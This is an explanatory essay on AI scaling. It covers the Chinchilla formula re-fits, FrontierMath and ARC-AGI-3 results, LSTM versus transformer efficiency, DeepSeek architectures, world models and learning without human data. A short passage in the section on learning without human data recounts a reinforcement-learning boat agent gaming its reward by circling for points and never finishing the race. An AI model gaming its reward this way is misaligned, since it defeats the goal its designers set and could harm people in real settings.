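These coefficients turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the DeepMind team had rounded b too heavily, and that its fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. The team later confirmed the second mistake. The re-fit changes the example as follows:

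| | Loss with Chinchilla's size and data | Loss with ten times both | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.82 |

The original formula predicts a slightly lower loss for the larger model than the re-fit predicts for a model of any size. The standard error on the new floor is 0.03, so the contradiction isn't firm, but the two fits clearly differ on how much further loss can fall. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests this kind of extrapolation. The formula matched the data it was fitted to well, but its predictions got worse the further the held-out models were beyond that range.

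The practical advice has held up better than the coefficients. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. Chinchilla used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and beat it on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later work has reproduced the result. Developers now often deliberately depart from equal scaling. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 100 times Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, because a small model is cheaper to run.

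### What a small fall in loss means

The original formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's. Yet on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. The two models also differed in some details of training, so the lower loss may not account for all of the gain. Still, a difference of a few hundredths in loss can clearly matter.

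This is because the loss averages over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose a skill matters at one token in a thousand, and learning it raises the probability of the right answer there from 50% to nearly 100%. The loss then falls by about 0.0007. The fall of 0.12 in the worked example could come from more than 170 such improvements, or from none if the network had only become a little better at guessing names and turns of phrase.

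A lower average error can also hide a weakness in one area. Hoffmann and colleagues compared models on separate kinds of text, and Chinchilla predicted most of them better than Jurassic-1, a much larger model from another company. Jurassic-1 was better on a collection of mathematics problems and on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

Pretraining rewards a network for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes, while reinforcement learning can reward it for getting correct results. A developer gives the model a mathematics problem or a programming task, lets it make many attempts, and has a computer check the results. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. No person has to write the solution, and the model can learn methods that no example showed it.

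Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has nearly an even chance of containing a success to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million, almost every batch contains only failures. Pretraining makes useful attempts frequent enough for the model to learn from them. Patel's believer expected success rates to climb from 1 in 100 to 90 in 100, after which developers could move on to longer tasks. Patel's sceptic replied that nobody had yet shown that reinforcement learning adds to a model's underlying abilities rather than bringing out ones it already had.

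Mathematics has been the clearest test since then, because its answers are easy to check. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that OpenAI's researchers celebrated in 2021 when a model scored 55% on basic word problems, on which children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. Five years later, models solve research problems in mathematics.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, was written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each Tier 4 problem condenses a short research project into a question with a checkable answer, and the hardest of them take a specialist several days. Models can write and run Python programs while they work, so the scores measure the combined performance of a network and its tools.

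The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, had reached 97.6% by September 2026. The model solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models tended to look for numerical shortcuts but that this solution was quite close to his own.

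| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The middle rows come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

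In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model can't match a wrong answer key, so part of the jump from 38% to 75% may come from the corrections. But they can't explain the whole rise since 2025. Models had solved only 3 problems by the launch, so even if all 3 were among the 31 that Epoch AI left unchanged, the starting score on those 31 would have been about 10%.

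OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and their solutions. If OpenAI had trained its models on these problems, the models should do better on them than on the ones Epoch AI keeps back. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the others, and GPT-5.4 Pro showed a similar pattern. This comparison is reassuring about those two models but doesn't cover Astra.

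How much of this came from scale is harder to say. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't separate their effects. The scores are strong evidence against the old worry that networks trained to predict text would never learn more than surface patterns, but weaker evidence for the purest version of the scaling hypothesis, because the second stage of training and the tools also contribute.

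Mathematics still has many problems harder than those in Tier 4. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested models on 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026, and required complete proofs that a computer could verify. Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem.

### Learning from few examples and after release

People learn language from a tiny fraction of the text these models need. Patel's sceptic compared a model's training data with 20,000 years of human input. He also gave the example of a child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system and immediately sees the night sky differently. One copy of Copernicus in the training data would not change a network this way, because training adjusts it in small steps and usually requires many examples of an idea in different settings.

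Once trained, however, a model can now learn some new things efficiently. ARC-AGI-3, a test made by ARC Prize, is a collection of unfamiliar games whose players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, when run with software that preserved its earlier reasoning, needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from little experience. It cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is general AI.

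So the weakness in learning from few examples is now mostly in training, where the parameters change. Astra learned the games with its parameters fixed, by keeping notes and reasoning about them. When people use a model at work, whatever it finds out also stays in the current text or in stored notes until its developer trains it again. OpenAI has given Astra a way to keep notes through long programming sessions and search its earlier work, because repeated summaries lost details such as why a repair had failed. Notes are a good substitute for learning when the lesson is a fact or a plan, but probably a poorer one for skills that people build over months of practice and could not easily write down.

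## How much the choice of architecture matters

Nearly all the evidence for scaling comes from one design, the transformer. With the same text and computing power, another kind of network might have done just as well or stopped improving much earlier. Two recent experiments seem to disagree about this. In one, replacing the transformer with a very different design hardly changed models' test scores, provided both predicted text equally well. In the other, the transformer needed far less computation than the design it replaced, and its advantage grew with the size of the training run.

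### Different designs at the same loss

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on ordinary text relates to its loss on tests. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a network saved at different points in training). Their nine tests covered common sense and school or academic knowledge, and they measured test loss only on the correct answers.

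The checkpoints from one training setup lie close to a smooth curve:

test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the text and on the test, and K and κ set the steepness and bend of the curve. The researchers changed one ingredient at a time, trained new models from scratch and checked whether they fell on the original curve. If they did, the ingredient had no effect on how well text prediction carries over to tests.

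One ingredient was the architecture, for which the researchers compared Llama, Meta's transformer, with Mamba, a state-space model. A state-space model reads text in order and updates a fixed-size summary at every token, instead of using attention. The table shows models with about 420 million parameters, each after roughly 8 billion tokens of training.

| Training data | Loss on that kind of text (Llama / Mamba) | Average test loss (Llama / Mamba) |
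|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 / 2.90 | 4.04 / 3.88 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 2.75 / 2.75 | 4.68 / 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.17 / 3.17 | 4.78 / 4.75 |

In each row the two designs predict their training text equally well, and their test losses differ by at most 0.16. Both do much better on the tests after training on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The area between the old curve and the new one, which measures the effect on the whole curve, was 0.22 when the data changed and 0.02 when the architecture changed. Model size, the length of the passages and the training settings also mattered very little.

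The claim by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that other architectures are unlikely to behave differently seems too strong. They tested three designs, two of which, GPT and Llama, are transformers. The largest models they trained had 420 million parameters, though they also included some larger models published by other groups. Some of the small models never beat chance on the harder tests, so a similar test loss does not always mean a similar skill. Their own training runs used passages no longer than about 3,000 tokens, and a model that keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text might lose more than one that uses attention when it has to find one detail in a whole book.

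### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

The curves don't show how much computation a model needs to reach a given loss. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that better methods had cut this amount by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible.

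Gundlach and colleagues measured each invention by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss and the new one needs only C/f, the gain is f. A gain of 2 means that the new method reaches the same loss with half the compute. They allowed f to change with C, whereas earlier work mostly treated it as fixed for each invention.

They began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer way of encoding each token's position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the formula that shapes each unit's output, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Rescaling the numbers before each step instead of after it reduced compute by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, the usual modern procedure for adjusting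 parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with an older procedure. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains were even smaller in combination. If the separate gains multiplied, a modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with four older parts, but the measured figure was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts suit one another, so an old part lowers efficiency more in a modern network than in its original one. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, gave a gain of 7.9 at this small scale, far below 22,000.

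### The transformer and the LSTM

Before the transformer, many language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its memory and what to discard. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text. For each design they fitted the best loss achieved at each level of compute:

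L = 1.9 + A/C^α

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest shrinks, and it came out at 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The small difference between the transformer's exponent of 0.093 and the LSTM's 0.067 compounds as the target loss falls. Halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the transformer (2^(1/0.093)) and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM (2^(1/0.067)). The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times to reach 4.4. The transformer with older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern one, so most of the advantage came from the original design rather than later refinements.

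Extending these curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives the following estimate:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts layers | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The second change is the switch from OpenAI's 2020 advice to the more equal scaling that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. It changes how developers use compute but leaves the architecture the same. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its gain from the Chinchilla formula, assuming that developers had followed the earlier advice. The gains from the first two changes both grow with scale. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and on that measure these two changes make up 88% of the total, with the transformer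 alone making up 72%.

The total of 3,360 leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, other inventions or errors in the fits. The estimate of 22,000 is also uncertain. Whitfill argued in 2025 that selection bias may have inflated it about tenfold. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change estimates of this kind by a factor of nearly 10.

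The length of the extrapolation is a bigger problem. The experiments reached roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating to about 100,000 times as much compute. A loss of 4.4 means the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 1.2%, compared with around 14% for Chinchilla, although the two models divide text into tokens differently. When the researchers made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also point out that LSTMs have been tuned much less at scale than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap.

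The factor of 352 is only a rough guess. The experiments provide much stronger evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least over the range they cover. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every variation the researchers tried.

### Why both results can hold

Computation improves ability in two steps: it lowers the loss, and a lower loss usually brings better test results. Gundlach and colleagues found that architecture has a large effect on the first step, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it has very little effect on the second. A developer who picks a worse design may therefore get much the same abilities at any given loss, but need many times more computation to reach that loss. If the budget runs out first, the developer won't get those abilities.

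Nobody has tested the two results together on the same models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not include LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues tested theirs only on text prediction. An LSTM and a transformer with the same loss might still differ in skills that have little effect on average loss, such as learning a new task from a few examples. Training both to the same low loss and comparing those skills would show whether they do, but according to the fitted curves, the LSTM would need a great deal of compute.

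Data can affect both steps. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained models with recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. They measured progress by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. But every recipe used a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest design change in Gundlach's account. Patel and Han also think the newer recipes were probably most valuable for making very large training runs possible, since training tends to break down as networks grow.

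### Improvements that look minor in small tests

A design change whose benefit grows with scale is hard to recognise early. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the transformer, if extended well below the range of the experiments, cross at around 10¹³ operations, so a test at that scale would have shown no advantage for the transformer. At 10¹⁶ operations, the LSTM is already behind by a factor of seven or eight, and at the scale of 2023 the estimated factor is in the hundreds. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some designs might do worse than existing ones in small tests and better in large ones.

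Researchers can also overrate a method by testing it only on small models. Careful filtering of training data helps small models, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites work in which the benefit shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han suspect that the data improvements they measured also help less at larger scale, because a large network has room for text that would waste space in a small one.

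Testing a new design at several sizes and comparing the slopes is much better than running a single small test, but a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the prediction after a long extrapolation, as the range from 485 to 35,860 shows. A company that can afford larger experiments doesn't have to extrapolate as far. Outside forecasters usually have less computing power, and they may not know which designs a company is testing.

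Past trends in efficiency are an unreliable guide for a similar reason. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which they assume improve efficiency by a constant factor of 2. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not rise when measured against a plain transformer. No new algorithms are invented during the series, so someone who extrapolates the first trend may be mistaking growth in computing power for progress in algorithms.

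The benefit of mixture-of-experts layers may grow with compute. Forethought reports that *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates it at 7-fold for 10²² operations, while *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates it at 20-fold for only 10²⁰. These estimates are far apart, but the benefit increases with compute in both studies. If that is right, Gundlach's factor of 2 is too low for large models.

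### What current models add to the transformer

Companies with the strongest closed models publish little about their designs. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters and describes their designs in detail, so its 2026 models show more clearly how the transformer has changed since 2017.

In a plain transformer, every token passes through all of every layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the usual small network with many separate ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers, each with 384 experts from which the router picks six, plus one expert that processes every token. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion, about 3%, are active for any one token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens therefore took roughly 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 10²⁵, operations. A plain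 transformer with as many parameters would have needed more than 30 times as many operations.

The router learns during training which experts to use, except in the first three layers, where a fixed rule chooses them according to the token. The word "expert" is misleading because engineers don't assign experts to subjects such as chemistry or French.

DeepSeek also changed attention, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Some layers of the model merge every four tokens or so into one entry and attend only to the 1,024 most relevant entries. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and attend to all the merged entries, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. Both kinds also attend to the last 128 tokens without merging them. At a million tokens, the model needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model needed, and 10% of the stored keys and values.

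Further changes help keep training stable. DeepSeek-V4 uses four parallel lists of numbers for each token instead of one, and mixes them between layers. It limits the mixing so that the numbers cannot grow out of control. Training still became unstable at times. The team found two fixes that worked, but says it doesn't fully understand why.

DeepSeek's next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), is simpler in some ways and more complicated in others. It uses one kind of compressed attention instead of two. But its 40 layers are divided into two halves, and most of a user's prompt passes through only the first half in full, so the model uses 8 billion active parameters per token to read the prompt and 16 billion to write a response. DeepSeek also added a separate network for images and a 196-billion-parameter memory from which the model looks up stored entries. In DeepSeek's own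 tests, the pretrained model roughly matches the largest V4 model with a third of the parameters, which the company credits partly to better data. Post-training used no new algorithm, and DeepSeek attributes all the substantive changes at that stage to the data and tasks.

"General-purpose" now describes these designs better than "simple". DeepSeek calls the V4 architecture "relatively complex", saying it kept many components it had already tried to reduce risk and hopes to remove some later. But nearly all the additions reduce the computation needed to run the network or make it easier to train, whatever the subject, and none is a planner or a grammar module. The image network and the lookup memory come closest to being parts with their own function. V4's training was more modular than its architecture. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming,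 then trained a single model to imitate them all.

Hanson expected most progress to come from many modest improvements. DeepSeek's models do include a long list of these, many borrowed from other groups. But in Gundlach's reconstruction, most of the gain comes from one change of architecture, although its benefit arrived over several years, as developers built larger models.

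## What modular and other designs might add

If the switch to the transformer brought most of the measured gain in efficiency, another change of design might bring a similar gain. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has to look for one. His 2012 image-recognition network, AlexNet, helped to show what scale could do, but he now says that AI is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Demis Hassabis gives roughly even odds that a big idea or two is still missing, but thinks existing techniques might also lead to general AI with some innovation. Transformer, which reports both men's views, also reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures.

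Few leading researchers expect scaling to stop producing gains soon, but they disagree about whether something will still be missing when those gains end. The best-funded alternatives have at most a handful of parts, far fewer than the specialised tools Hanson described, and one arguably has fewer parts than a chatbot.

### World models

A world model is a learned model of how things change, including what happens when somebody acts. People seem to use one when they imagine that a glass would fall if they knocked it off the table. Yann LeCun believes language models lack a good one, and his company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build one.

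His design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts raw video has to guess every pixel, including the flutter of every leaf, and most of that detail is both unpredictable and unimportant. A JEPA predicts a summary instead. One network, the encoder E, compresses a scene x into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor P, takes that list and a possible action a, and predicts the list for the scene y that will follow. Training reduces

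error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

The encoder can drop the leaves because the error doesn't depend on them. It could also give every scene the same list, which would make the error zero but the model useless, so the training method has to prevent that.

To plan, the system encodes the current scene and a picture of the goal. It then uses the predictor to test many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. A robot can take the first action, look again and repeat the calculation.

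Meta's V-JEPA 2, a version for video, offers the clearest result so far. A robot running it moved particular objects on command without having seen them before, which is real generalisation, but the tasks were short and specific. LeCun hopes the same kind of planning will eventually work for abstract goals, such as launching a product in a new market, which a system would have to break into steps and sub-steps.

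Other companies build world models that do generate pixels. Google's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an AI agent can explore, but only for a few minutes, and the agent can do little more than walk and jump. Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs has written that Genie 3 and its own similar model show what a viewer would see, not what is there. A generated city can look perfect from the air but stop being coherent when someone drives through it. LeCun would expect this flaw in a system trained to generate accurate pixels, but an undertrained model might also have it. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2.

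If Cameron is right, world models need a bigger network and far more data, as GPT-2 did. Supporters of scaling can therefore accept LeCun's change to the training target and still expect most of the improvement to come from scaling. The data will be harder to get than text was. Some companies already pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do the laundry.

Developers can also put an ordinary language model in charge of a robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test by the company Artificial Analysis. Nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. All nine steered it through a warehouse without touching the packages. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model got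 a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

Text is probably a poor way to learn grasping, so this result supports LeCun's case. But the scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 46.1 out of 100, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. The controls may also cause some of the difficulty. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, the company Robocurve let Astra adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once. With the old controls, Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. With the new controls, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts and took a median of 4 minutes.

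### Networks joined to symbols

Symbolic AI systems such as Cyc store knowledge as explicit statements and rules. A correct rule holds for every case it covers, and a person can read it. But somebody has to write the rules, and they tend to fail on cases the writer didn't foresee. Neurosymbolic systems combine rules or structured concepts with a neural network to try to get the benefits of both.

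Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but always has some holes. He thinks the human mind works by constantly revising a graph of concepts, in which each point is an idea and each line is a relation. Adding a point for "number" or "entropy" let people make connections they could not make before. A language model's parameters are fixed after training, so in Cao's view it can recombine what it has stored but cannot invent such a concept on its own. He wants to connect the model to a symbolic procedure that can invent new concepts.

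The company's showpiece is a 3D-printed sheet. The company says an engineer asked for one that was strong, flexible and light, and the system proposed a layered lattice of scales like a butterfly's wing, which worked. Transformer's reporter and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got printable designs that looked passable to them, though neither is an expert. Scientists have published papers on butterfly-wing lattices for decades. The example therefore doesn't show that the symbolic part was needed. A better example would be hard to find, because it is difficult to prove that an idea has no precedent in a model's training data.

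Less ambitious hybrids have a much better record. AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network with a search procedure and the rules of Go, both written by programmers, and the models that solved FrontierMath problems could write and run Python. Neither example conflicts with "The Bitter Lesson", which argues for search and against programming knowledge directly into a system.

A large network may also be able to write its own symbols. When ARC Prize studied how GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, it found that Astra kept notes in a shorthand it had made up for each game. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another set-up, Astra could also run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to model the guards' patrols, and used a fourth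 to check its predictions against what happened.

These programs are explicit, readable models that Astra built and revised after training, which is much of what Cao says language models need. They support his view that symbols are useful, but weaken his case for designing a separate system to handle them. They don't show whether Astra could invent a concept as far-reaching as entropy, because the games have a small number of fixed rules that someone had already thought of.

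### Learning without human data

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, left DeepMind in 2026 and raised more than $1 billion for a company called Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build a system that becomes superhuman entirely through trial and error, without imitating people. His plan, which is not modular, keeps the second stage of a language model's training, reinforcement learning, and drops the first.

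A system that learns this way has to work out which of its actions deserve the credit when a reward arrives much later. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described one solution, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. The system keeps an estimate V(s) of the total reward it expects from situation s. When an action brings it to a new situation s′ with an immediate reward r, it changes the old estimate:

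new V(s) = V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a player gives itself a 50% chance of winning, then moves to a position it rates at 80%. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, the estimate for the earlier position rises from 0.50 to 0.53 before the game ends. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system appears to follow much the same rule.

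The best evidence for Silver's plan is still AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of the method to chess and shogi, which beat specialised programs including the chess program Stockfish. What AlphaZero learned about chess didn't help it play Go, but Silver is betting that the same learning method will work in new domains even when the skills don't transfer.

But board games suit this method unusually well. The rules provide a perfect simulator, and even two players moving at random will eventually finish a game, so a program has results to learn from at the start. A program that types at random will almost never produce working software. Language models avoid this problem because they are pretrained first, and supporters of scaling see no reason to give up pretraining.

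Real-world experience is also slow to collect. Florida requires 50 hours of supervised driving for a licence, whereas Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and the system can only drive. A good world model could reduce the real-world experience a system needs by letting it simulate actions before trying them, so Silver's plan may need LeCun's.

A designer also has to decide what to reward. In OpenAI's early days, its researchers trained a system on a boat-racing video game, and the boats circled to collect points and never finished the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Convergent Research, argues that the world may have "dodged a bullet" when language models came first. A network trained on human writing picks up something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust. A system trained only on reward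 has no such starting point, and the same kind of failure would be much more serious in a hospital or a power grid.

### What the brain suggests

LeCun, Cao and Silver all appeal to the human brain in some way. So do people who favour scaling, and some evidence supports each view.

The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, is involved in perception, language and planning, and has broadly the same layered structure almost everywhere. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation, and that its regions do different jobs mainly because they have different connections. Experiments on newborn ferrets support this proposal. When researchers redirected signals from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, that part developed cells that responded to visual patterns. If the same kind of circuit can develop to process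 either sight or sound, the two senses may not have required separately evolved designs.

Size also seems to matter a great deal. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a blog post, says that intelligence rises slowly with brain size across species, much as loss falls slowly as a network grows. Primates get more intelligence from a given brain size than most other mammals, apparently because they pack their neurons more densely, which would explain why elephants and whales have bigger brains than people without being more intelligent. So a change of design did help at some point, by improving the returns to size, as the transformer did.

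People differ from one another far more than this curve predicts. Adult human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two. If brains obeyed the Chinchilla formula, a brain with 20% more capacity would reduce the error due to limited size by only about 6%. Yet some people make scientific discoveries while others struggle with simple problems. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* considers several explanations. Tiny reductions in error may make many new tasks possible near the human level, as they seem to do in language models. Many small genetic mutations may add noise to the brain's signals or disturb its connections. Human differences may also look larger than they are, because intelligence tests leave out everything that nearly everyone can do. The paper treats differences in architecture as less likely, since they should come in distinct types, whereas test scores vary continuously.

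In the comments on the post, a reader compared people to copies of one network trained with slightly different settings on slightly faulty chips, and the author agreed that settings explained the pattern better than architecture. If so, the differences between people show that size isn't the only factor, but they are weak evidence for special parts.

The evidence for special parts is better elsewhere in the brain. The hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, and the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, both have circuits quite unlike those of the neocortex. Within the neocortex, most people use roughly the same patch to recognise faces. Experience could have produced that patch, since everyone sees a lot of faces, though babies only minutes old, who have had almost no time to learn, already prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face over other patterns.

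An inborn preference like this is a small thing to build in. It only makes the baby look at faces, which gives a general learner the data it needs to learn to recognise people. Marblestone suspects that humans may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. A bias towards faces doesn't help anyone work out how a protein folds, so engineers might need to give an AI a few good biases for its own work rather than copy the ones that evolution gave people.

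### Whether training can supply the missing parts

Engineers would not have to design a world model or a working memory if training produced one. To know whether training has done so, researchers have to look inside the network, because a good test score could come from a good internal model or from a large collection of tricks.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) separates two ways in which complex behaviour can arise. In physics, huge numbers of simple parts form something that needs only a short description. For example, we can predict how a river flows without following each molecule of water. Brains, economies and language models instead absorb complicated structure from complicated surroundings, and learning adjusts each of their parts individually. A language model can therefore have a simple design and still owe its abilities to the complexity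 of human writing. As evidence of emergence, Krakauer and colleagues want to see the network form a compact internal description that it uses and can carry over to other tasks. A pocket calculator is better than people at arithmetic, but only because engineers gave it many separate functions, and it can't draw an analogy between any two of them.

One experiment comes close to meeting the first part of this standard. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from Othello, a game played with discs on a grid, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. *Transformer* reports that the network's internal activity came to represent the board, and that the network used this representation to choose its moves. The network had no built-in part for tracking the discs, but it learned one because the discs' positions determine which moves can come next.

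A later study of New York City had a very different result. Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions until their predictions were almost perfect, then reconstructed the map the networks had apparently learned. It was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. The networks may not have needed a better map for ordinary journeys, since pieces of a map are enough to give directions between familiar places, but they should have trouble when a road is closed.

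So a network can predict almost perfectly with either a coherent or an incoherent model, and tests on familiar cases won't show which it has. This is a concrete version of LeCun's worry about language models. But both networks were small and specialised, and neither result establishes which kind of model a large language model has of any particular subject.

Psychologists who hold the global workspace theory think that the brain's many specialised processes work separately and share their results through a small central store. A designer who believed the theory might well build such a store as a module. Anthropic reported that Claude, a large model, developed something similar through training alone, and that multi-step reasoning seemed to depend on it. If other researchers confirm this, it will be the best example so far of training producing a part that a modular designer would have built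 in. Claude's workspace is only a temporary store, however, so it does not help the model keep a new skill after the conversation ends.

Krakauer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models had at best acquired many separate abilities, and that intelligence means doing "more with less". Astra's play a year later is hard to reconcile with the first claim. With software that preserved its earlier reasoning, the model finished levels of games it had never seen with an average of 51.7% fewer actions than the human baseline. That looks much like doing more with less when measured in actions, though not in electricity.

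### Parts placed around the model

The qualification about software matters because Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software used. ARC Prize tested the model in September 2026 with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses features that OpenAI provides to its customers. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long, which is called compaction.

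Astra's scores with each harness, according to how much reasoning it did before each move, were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The percentages measure how efficiently the model completes levels compared with a typical human player, not the share of games it wins. If the human finishes a level in h actions and the model finishes it in a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a limit on the credit for beating the human. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Later levels count for more. A score of 62.7% could come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human, or from playing most levels well and failing the others.

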